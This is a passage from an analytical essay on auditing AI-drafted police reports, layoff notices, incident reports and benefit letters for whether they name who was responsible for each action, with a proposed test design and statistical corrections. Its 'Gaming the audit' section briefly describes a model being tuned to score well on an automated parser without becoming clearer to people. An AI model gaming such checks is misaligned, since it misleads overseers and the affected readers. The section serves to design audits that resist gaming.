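Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found similar problems in Hertfordshire, England, where police tried a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Its first version was poor at describing the specific incident clearly, and its statements contained small errors and omissions. One statement said a woman had average height and brown hair, although Calder and colleagues note that nobody had described her in the interview. In a case that depended on identifying someone, an invented description could point to the wrong person. As a useful safeguard, both the witness and the officer had to agree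 on the final statement. The steps Axon describes for its own system don't include a check by the people in the report.

### What 92 supervisors noticed

Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tested whether experienced supervisors would notice if a model had made a report worse. They recruited 92 American police supervisors, ranked sergeant or above, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomized trial, without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. Officers had used Draft One, the AI tool, for 20 of the 80 reports, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organization that opposes the technology.

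The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They gave both kinds similar scores for overall quality and approved about 22% of each, but they rated the assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy. The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that the difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

The accuracy result is a reason for concern but needs to be replicated. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and its p-value was 0.038. If six independent ratings were tested on reports that did not differ, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The assisted reports scored lower on all six ratings, which the researchers treat as further evidence. However, the same people rated the same reports on every scale, so a supervisor who disliked a report might have marked it down on several. The sample was also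 small, with twenty assisted reports.

The study measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors rather than counting errors against the footage, so it doesn't show whether the assisted reports contained more mistakes about who did what. Supervisors also rated the assisted reports as less complete in a respect where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to leave things out. They approved these reports anyway, so their approval is weak evidence that a report is complete.

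Axon's own evidence is more favorable. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the experts did not rate accuracy. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervisors surveyed after a trial in one department perceived improvements in quality and completeness. These were general impressions, whereas the 92 reviewers judged particular reports without knowing how officers had written them.

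None of these evaluations measured whether readers could identify who had carried out each action. The closest ratings were "accuracy" and "completeness", but a report could lose points on either for an unrelated error, such as a wrong street name.

### Whether officers catch the errors

The officer who was at the scene can correct a draft better than a supervisor can, if the officer reads it carefully. Some departments check that officers do so by having the software plant errors in drafts. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* gives an example from Warren, Michigan, in which the main suspect has a convincing alibi "involving a time loop". Warren's officers must find and delete such errors, but they only have to write 10% of each narrative themselves. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* describes a pilot that also uses planted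 errors and runs until the end of 2026.

An absurd alibi in the draft tests whether the officer has looked at it, but not whether they would notice that it had swapped the names of two brothers. A department could measure this by planting plausible misattributions in drafts about old cases during training, so that a missed error would not end up in a real report.

Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and later examined how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, their conference abstract summarizing the findings, reports that errors in such a report could distort people's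 memory and perceptions of the incident, and that actively reviewing the content only partly protected against this.

Draft One relies on officers' memories to correct its drafts, which is a problem if reading a draft can alter those memories. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, attach a disclosure to Draft One reports in which the officer affirms that the text accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events". An officer could sign that honestly even after the draft had altered the recollection. Rewatching the footage before signing would be a better check, but it would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

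### Why outsiders could not check

Drawing on police records and Axon's manuals and marketing, EFF reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its first draft. The officer copied the edited text into the department's own system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and their lawyers.

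Without the AI draft, an auditor can find an error in the final report but can't tell whether the model or the officer introduced it. If the report names the wrong attacker, the model may have confused two speakers, or the officer may have changed a correct sentence. Axon's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not what the model or the officer had written.

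Even finding the reports could be difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which adds a disclosure to each one, found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025 by searching for the product's name.

EFF, a campaigning group, argues that Axon designed Draft One to avoid accountability. This is EFF's interpretation of the company's motives, but the product manager confirmed that Axon chose not to store the drafts.

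Keeping drafts made more work for police and prosecutors in the Hertfordshire trial, because police had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement. Calder and colleagues also point out that if an early draft contains an invented detail, a defense lawyer could argue that the witness changed their story. They find no consensus in England and Wales on how police should record and disclose such drafts.

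Failing to keep records can also weaken a prosecution. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two decisions by a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona. In one, he released a drunk-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the trooper's statement Truleo had written. According to a disclosure, all the facts came from the trooper's own account, but the paperwork did not include that account. In the other, he found probable cause for some misdemeanor charges but gave limited weight to a Draft One narrative for a similar reason.

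### What California and Utah require

California (SB 524) and Utah (SB 180) passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the two laws' main requirements, as Police1 and EFF describe them.

| Requirement | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in the report | Yes | Yes |
| Identify the AI program | Yes | No |
| Have the officer vouch for the report | Yes | Yes |
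| Keep the first AI draft | Yes, for as long as the official report | No |
| Keep an audit trail | Yes, for the same period | No |

Under Utah's law, readers can tell that a model helped write a report, and an officer is answerable for the result. An auditor can compare the draft with the final report only if the department has chosen to keep the draft.

California's law makes that comparison possible. The audit trail must also identify the program's user and any footage used to create the report, so an auditor knows which recording to ask for. But the rule on keeping drafts does not cover the footage, which departments keep or delete under separate rules. If the footage has been deleted, the auditor can still see what the officer changed but can't check those changes against the recording.

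With the recording, the AI draft and the final report, an auditor can trace a misattribution. If the recording shows that a man threw the first punch but both the draft and the final report attribute it to a woman, the software made the error and the officer missed it. If the error is only in the final report, the officer introduced it. The auditor would also need the transcript to find out whether a software error occurred in transcribing the speech or in drafting the report from a correct transcript.

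The law gives no general right to see these records. A defendant's lawyer can seek them in a criminal case, but a researcher has to ask the police department, and California's public-records law lets police withhold much of their investigative material. Draft One, as EFF described it in July 2025, kept no first draft, so it could not have complied with the California bill.

### Layoff notices

Employers usually have no duty to disclose that a model wrote a layoff notice, so the practice could be common even if few companies admit to it.

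The source record for a real company like Norvale would consist of board minutes, emails between executives, lists of people selected for dismissal, and the authorizations for dismissing them. Workers rarely see any of it unless they sue. In Europe they can request the personal data a company holds about them, but this may not include discussions of why a site should close.

The main American law on layoff notices, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, generally applies to employers with at least 100 employees. It requires 60 days' written notice of many plant closings and mass layoffs. The notice to a worker must give the expected date, state whether the layoff is permanent, and include the name and telephone number of a company official to contact. The notice does not have to name whoever ordered the closure or give the reasons for it.

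Naming a contact could make misattribution more likely. If Norvale's notice ended with the name of its head of human resources, workers looking for a decision-mamight assume that person was responsible rather than Keller. The notice could comply with the law and still lead workers to blame someone listed only as a contact. An annotator test would detect this error, which a check for whether the notice names somebody would miss.

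British law requires more explanation. An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must give their representatives written reasons and its proposed method of selection. It does not have to name the person who made the proposal.

No well-known study measures how often readers can tell from an AI-drafted layoff notice who made the decision, though researchers in management or employment law may have done smaller studies. The police evidence is a poor substitute because a model writing from a conversation can make different errors than one writing from a short list of decisions.

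### Engineering incident reports

Software companies are more open about using models for incident reports. Datadog and PagerDuty, which sell software for monitoring systems and managing outages, offer features that draft a review from the record of an incident. Google's security team reported in 2024 that a model roughly halved the time spent writing incident summaries, and that readers rated its summaries higher than ones people had written. Those overall ratings do not show whether the summaries made clear who had done what.

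The source record is often much better than it is for a layoff. Logs show which account changed a setting and when, and chat messages may show who approved the change. But if engineers share an account, or an automated tool makes changes under one engineer's name, a draft based on the logs may blame someone who did nothing.

Employees can often consult these records, but customers normally see only a public summary. They may learn only that a configuration change caused the outage. A company may leave out an engineer's name because it holds blameless reviews, but that doesn't explain omitting the team that approved the change.

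The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires organizations in important sectors to send the authorities a final report on a significant incident, normally within a month of the full incident notification. The report must include the type of threat or root cause that likely triggered the incident. "Misconfigured server" could satisfy that requirement without identifying who misconfigured it. Checking whether AI drafts still identify who was responsible would be easier for these reports than for most documents because the logs already exist, but the published evidence on AI drafting mostly concerns speed and overall quality.

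### Letters about benefits, credit and insurance

Public agencies and insurers have also begun to use models for letters and decisions. In 2024, Nevada planned to have a Google system analyze transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and recommend decisions for a human referee to review. The American insurer Allstate told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's models were writing most of the emails its representatives send to claimants. Neither example shows how clearly the resulting letters identify who made the decision.

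American law often requires such letters to give reasons. It is much less demanding about names, as these examples show.

| Decision | Reasons | Who must be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of consumer credit | Specific reasons, in the notice or on request | The lender |
| Refusal based on a credit report | Covered by the rule above | The credit bureau that supplied the report |
| Denial of a claim under an employer's health plan | Specific reasons and the plan terms behind them | On appeal, medical experts the plan consulted |
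| Cut in Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes | Specific reasons and the regulations behind them | No individual decision-maker |
| Denial of treatment by a California health plan | Reasons and the criteria used | In letters to the doctor, the professional responsible |

A refusal letter that mentions a credit bureau could lead applicants to think the bureau had refused them, much as the Norvale notice leads readers to attribute the closure to the board. The Fair Credit Reporting Act therefore requires the lender to state that the bureau did not make the decision. A company could similarly add "the board approved the closure but did not propose it" to a layoff notice, if the record showed this.

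The California rule comes closest to requiring a named decision-maker. When a health plan refuses treatment that a doctor has requested, its letter to the doctor must include the name and telephone number of the health professional responsible, though its letter to the patient need not. The state also bars plans from leaving decisions on medical necessity to AI alone, so there should be a professional to name.

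People refused benefits or health cover often have better access to the source record than dismissed workers do. Someone whose employer's health plan denies a claim can request the relevant documents for free, and someone appealing a Medicaid decision can examine their case file before the hearing. They could compare the letter with the record themselves, although few will know they can. A researcher would need their consent, or an agency willing to share files with the personal details removed.

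Requiring reasons can improve a letter without showing which person made the decision. "We denied your claim because the treatment was not medically necessary" gives a reason and identifies the insurer, but the patient can't tell whether a doctor reviewed the case. As with layoff notices, there is no well-known measurement of how often AI-drafted letters keep that information when the record contains it.

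## Putting the tests together in one audit

An auditor could run the parser, annotator and reader tests on the same drafts and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this, so the audit below is a proposal. Its tests come from existing research in those three areas, but many of its statistical methods come from work on other problems, such as estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

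The auditor would:

1. list the harmful actions in each source record, with the responsible party for each;
2. have the model write several drafts from each record;
3. add a draft written by a person and a version that names the agent of every action;
4. give all of these to the parser, the annotators and the readers;
5. compare the results with the record and with one another, and correct for the parser's mistakes;
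6. repair the drafts and test them again.

### Deciding what to measure

Liu and colleagues, whose definition of erasure fits the Norvale notice, follow measurement theory in deciding what to measure before choosing how to measure it. They criticize a study of "geographic erasure" that measured how often a model completed "I am from" with a country's name and compared this with the country's share of the world's English speakers. It isn't clear why the two should match, or whether a mismatch would mean the erasure of the country or of its English speakers.

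A score for "accountability" would have the same weakness. A narrower target is agent recall at the level of person or office, meaning the share of harmful actions for which a worker who has only the notice can correctly name who was responsible. A parser's score takes less work to get and can stand in for this measure, but the auditor has to show how closely the two match.

Before seeing any drafts, the auditor should list the actions, the level of identification required for each, and whether a letterhead counts. The list should also include some welcome or neutral actions. For example, if Keller had set up a hardship fund for the dismissed workers, the auditor would check whether the notice named her for that.

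### Collecting the drafts

A model can write a different notice each time from the same record, so the Norvale draft might be its best or its worst. Five drafts from each of 20 records would give a fair idea of how it usually writes these notices, whereas a hundred drafts from the Norvale record alone would cover only one closure and one set of decision-makers.

The human draft should come from someone who writes such notices at work, using the same record and instructions. If that person also leaves out Keller, the cause may be the instructions or the conventions of layoff notices, in which case replacing the model would not fix the omission.

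The version that names every agent could be a fresh text or an edit of the model's draft, and the choice affects what the comparison can show. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) describes the trade-off. It cites an experiment that used four professionally produced videos of a crime, varying the actors' race while keeping details such as the location fixed. This makes race easier to isolate, but four videos may not represent other crimes. Drawing texts at random from a model or a database gives a more representative sample but introduces other differences. For instance, social-media posts with profanity may cover different topics from posts without it.

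Comparing the human draft with the model's shows how the model's notices differ from the ones people would write. But the two drafts will differ in length, warmth and much else, so if readers blame Keller more after the human draft, the auditor can't tell which difference caused this. An edit that changes only the agents is a better way to find out what omitting them does. Ben-Michael and Branson extend their method to cases where AI adds or removes the feature under study, so a model could make these edits on hundreds of drafts, though a person should still check that it changed nothing else.

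Even a careful edit changes more than whether the sentence names the agent. Adding "by the human resources department" also makes the sentence longer and more formal. The auditor could add an equally long but irrelevant detail to the original, such as the depot's street address, to see whether length alone affects readers.

### Scoring the Norvale draft

The table shows what the parser and annotator tests would give for the original draft, assuming that the parsers make no mistakes.

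| Test | Correct person or office | Wrong party | Correct if "the company" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-only parser | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Noun-aware parser | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Annotators | 1 of 4 | Up to 1 of 4 | Up to 4 of 4 |

The one correct answer is the board, for its approval. The draft itself never mentions the company, so annotators reach 4 of 4 only if they answer "Norvale" for the other three actions and the auditor counts the letterhead. Even if the letterhead counts, an annotator who thinks the board ordered the closure gets 3 of 4.

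A worker who reads the notice to find out who made "the difficult decision" could easily make the same mistake. A review can't decide anything, so she could conclude that the board did, especially since approval sounds final. If she complained to the board's chair, the chair could truthfully reply that the board only approved someone else's order.

In the reader test, the questions about who acted come before the blame ratings. The list of parties to rate has to include Keller, whom readers of the original draft have never heard of. Readers must therefore not be able to go back and change their earlier answers. The list should also include an uninvolved executive, such as the finance director. If readers blame the finance director as much as Keller, they are blaming executives in general.

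### When the tests disagree

If annotators identify far more agents than the parser does, the auditor should look at the words the annotators marked as support. If they marked a separate sentence that the parser did not analyze, and that sentence names Keller as the person who made the decisions, the draft does identify her and the annotators' score is more accurate. If they marked only the letterhead, or nothing, they were guessing and the parser's blank result is more accurate. If they marked a name in the clause itself, the parser missed it.

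A high parser score with a low annotator score can mean that the name is hard to find. People read the ninth paragraph less attentively than the first, while a parser processes both the same way. The auditor can show the annotators the sentence where the parser found the name. If they now agree that it identifies Keller, the draft has the information but needs reorganizing. If they still don't, the parser has probably attached her name to the wrong action.

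Annotators may also do much better than ordinary readers, because they answer a question about every action and can reread the notice. Suppose 90% of annotators but only 40% of readers correctly answer that Keller ended the health cover. Workers could fairly complain that they didn't learn of her role, even though the company could fairly claim to have disclosed it. The auditor should report both figures, but the readers' figure is a better measure of how well the notice informs people.

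If readers correctly identify Keller but blame her less than readers of the edited version do, the problem is different. Readers of the agentless police story may have responded this way. Naming Keller again would add little, so the auditor should look at the verbs and what else the notice emphasizes.

The version that names every agent helps show whether a low score comes from a bad draft or a bad test. The parser and the annotators should both score close to 100% on it. If the parser recovers only 80% of the agents there, its errors partly explain a low score on the model's drafts. The opposite check, for language-model annotators, uses a version with every mention of the responsible parties deleted.

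### Correcting for the parser's mistakes

If the auditor knows how often the parser goes wrong, simple arithmetic can correct its score across a batch of drafts. Let *r* be the true share of actions for which the drafts identify the right party. Let *s* be the chance that the parser finds a party who is recoverable, and *f* the chance that it credits the draft with the right party when the text doesn't support this. Then the score the auditor observes is

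> observed = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

and rearranging gives

> *r* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the observed score is 0.50, *s* is 0.80 and *f* is 0.05, then *r* = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. This means that 60 of every 100 actions have a recoverable agent. The parser finds the agent in 48 of those 60 and wrongly credits 2 of the other 40 with a recoverable agent, for a total of 50, which matches the observed score.

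Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that judge other models' answers. The misattribution rate needs its own correction, with its own *s* and *f*, because a parser may be good at finding the right party but poor at detecting when a draft assigns responsibility to the wrong one.

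The auditor has to estimate *s* and *f* from a sample that careful annotators have checked by hand, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the parser scored 1,000 actions, and annotators checked 100 with a recoverable agent and 100 without, the interval around 0.60 would run from about 0.53 to 0.69. Scoring a million actions would still leave a margin of about 7 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-checked sample. By the paper's rule of thumb, the auditor should check about twice as many actions with a recoverable agent as without. The real interval would be somewhat wider, since the formula treats actions as independent and a draft that omits one agent may well omit others.

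With error rates like these, the parser may hardly be worth using. Annotators could estimate *r* directly by labeling 200 randomly chosen actions, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the auditor instead used those labels to correct the parser and ran it on an unlimited number of drafts, the margin would be about 6 points, according to Lee and colleagues' formulas. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on one benchmark was accurate enough to beat direct human labeling, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A parser is more useful if it is more accurate, or if the auditor can reuse its error rates for many batches.

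Reusing error rates is risky, however, especially between human and machine drafts. Instruction-tuned models tend to use more nominalizations than people do, which makes their drafts harder to parse. Suppose *s* is 0.80 for the model's drafts and 0.90 for human ones, *f* is 0.05 for both, and true recall is 60% for the model and 55% for people. The parser's scores would be 50% for the model and about 52% for people. If the auditor corrected both scores with the model's error rates, the human drafts would score 62% and the model's 60%, even though true recall is 5 points lower for the human drafts.

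Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged the answers. For one judge, the equivalent of *s* − *f* was only 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A small *s* − *f* is a warning in itself, because dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

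*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, had to make the same assumption. The researchers measured their classifier's error rates on a sample built around AI reviews, then applied those rates to comparisons between human reviews. They call the assumption plausible but untested. An auditor can avoid it by hand-checking a separate sample for each kind of draft.

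*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false detections matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If drafts were so vague that they identified the right party for only 5% of actions, the parser in the example would report about 9%, and more than half of its detections would be false. The correction removes this error only if *f* is accurate for those drafts, so an auditor who estimated *f* from clear, easy notices could get a misleading answer.

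The formula is also useless for a single notice. The verb-only parser scored zero on the Norvale draft, which the formula turns into −0.07. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-detection rate, and that a negative value is meaningless.

A misattribution rate of zero can be falsely reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect and reported no defects in one set of conversations. The paper argues that without independent human checks, such a zero reveals nothing about the true rate. The same is true of the verb-only parser's zero for Norvale. The paper also warns against applying error rates measured in one unit to another, so an auditor who scores actions should not use error rates measured on sentences.

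### How many readers, and how many notices

Reader tests need large groups because the effects are modest. Moreno-Medina and colleagues describe their 9-point effect on moral responsibility as a 13% drop, which implies a fall from about 69% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the 5% significance level, the number of readers for each version is

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.09² ≈ 440

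The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two products measure how much yes-or-no answers vary within each group, and 0.09 is the difference to detect. Starting from the 72% in the researchers' appendix gives about 420 people per group. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number needed. An audit that compares the model's draft, the human draft and the fully named version therefore needs about 1,320 people, plus another 440 if a fourth group reads the source record.

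That calculation covers variation between readers but not between notices. In the police experiment, everyone read about the same incident, so the result is good evidence about that incident and weaker evidence about police shootings in general. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers who want to generalize beyond the texts or pictures they used should treat them statistically as a sample, just like participants. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new materials, and often more of them, as well as new people.

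Suppose that omitting the agent lowers the share of readers who assign responsibility by 9 percentage points on average, but the effect varies between records with a standard deviation of 6 points. The reduction might be 15 points for a depot closure and 3 for a cut in overtime.

| Records in the test | Readers needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 4 | About 3,400 |
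| 20 | About 530 |
| 40 | About 480 |

With three records or fewer, adding readers would only make the estimate for those particular records more precise. With 20 records, each version of each notice needs only about 27 readers. If anything, the calculation is too favorable to tests with few records, because the auditor would also have to estimate the 6 points from the same data. The calculation assumes that each person reads one notice and that every record appears in both of the versions being compared. If the model wrote five drafts from a record, the auditor should divide that record's readers among all five, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

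An auditor who lacks the resources for this can still run the parser and annotator tests, and report that the effect on readers is unknown. The auditor can also report a single badly written notice as a finding about that notice. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers usually look for erasure as a pattern across many outputs, and encourage them to consider cases where a single output is enough. The Norvale draft, for example, omits Keller even if the model's other drafts don't.

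### Gaming the audit

A company that knows how the audit works could raise its scores without telling workers much more, for example by naming a junior employee. Suppose a benefits clerk, Tom Ashby, entered the end date for the health cover on Keller's instructions. "Tom Ashby ended the health cover on 31 May" has an active verb and would pass any test that checks only whether the draft names somebody. It would fail the comparison with the record, unless the company had also added Ashby's data entry to the record as a separate action. In that case, the draft would earn a point for naming someone who had no say in the decision, and Ashby might receive the angry phone calls. The auditor should report agent recall separately for making decisions and for carrying them out.

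Padding the record with minor actions can also inflate a draft's score. A draft scores 90% if it names human resources for nine actions such as collecting badges, closing email accounts and canceling parking permits, but omits who ordered the closure. An independent person should therefore choose the actions, and the auditor should report the most serious ones individually.

A notice can also name people freely when they have done something harmless or kind:

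> Maria Keller thanked every colleague at Dunmore for their service and has set up a hardship fund. 212 roles were eliminated.

Agent recall covers only harmful actions, so mentioning the fund does not raise it. But the notice seems open, and a cruder measure, such as the share of sentences that name a person, would give it a higher score. The auditor's list therefore includes welcome actions too. If the model's drafts identify the agent for 90% of the welcome actions and 40% of the harmful ones, they name people selectively, whether or not anyone asked for that.

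Burying the name is harder to catch because the information is in the document. Keller might appear once, on the second page, in a paragraph about returning company laptops. The parser and a patient annotator would both find her. Moreno-Medina and colleagues expect the first sentence of a news story to have an outsized effect on how viewers understand it, but their experiment did not vary where the agent appeared, so it can't show the effect of a late mention. An auditor could measure this by having one group of annotators read only the first paragraph and another read the whole notice. If agent recall is 10% for the first group and 90% for the second, the company has disclosed the name where few people will see it.

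A model can also learn to write notices that score well on the parser. If a company keeps adjusting its prompt until the parser's score rises, the model may write stilted notices that repeat Keller's name in every clause, or put names in positions that the parser handles well but people overlook. The auditor should withhold some records and at least one of the tests from the company. If the parser's score then rises but the annotators' score does not, the adjustments have made the notices easier to parse without making them clearer to people.

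### Repairing a draft

Once the audit has found which agents are missing, somebody can put them back. For each blank or wrong answer, the auditor gives the editor, who may be a person or a model, the action, the responsible party and the required level of identification, all from the record. The rest of the draft should stay as it is unless it conflicts with the record or isn't supported by it. A repaired Norvale notice might read:

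> With the approval of the board, Maria Keller, the chief operating officer, made the difficult decision to close the Dunmore depot. The human resources department dismissed 212 colleagues and notified them by email. Keller ended their health coverage on 31 May.

This version keeps the company's tone, including the word "difficult", which the record neither supports nor contradicts. It removes the mention of the strategic review, which is not in the record. It also drops "As a result" because, once the notice names Keller, those words could suggest that she also ordered the dismissals.

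Published tests of this kind of repair are hard to find. The closest is Minnema and colleagues' attempt to rewrite Italian reports of femicide, in which a model without the facts of the case invented a second victim. An editor who has the record is less likely to invent anything, but the retest must still check for new errors as well as restored names. It should include a question whose correct answer is "cannot tell", such as "Who ordered the dismissals?" If several annotators answer "Keller", the repair has replaced an omission with a misattribution.

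The retest needs new annotators and readers. On the repaired notice, a noun-aware parser and attentive annotators should each score 4 of 4. A verb-only parser will score 3, because the board's role is still expressed by the noun "approval". Changing "approval" to "the board approved" would gain the last point, but people can already tell from the notice who approved the closure, so there is no need to rewrite it just to raise the parser's score.

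Repairing the Norvale notice won't improve later ones, so the company should also change the instructions that produced it. A reasonable first attempt is "For each action in the record, state which person or office took it." The auditor then has the model write new drafts from records that nobody used while revising the instructions, and runs the tests again. If those drafts still leave out Keller's counterparts, the instruction has not worked.
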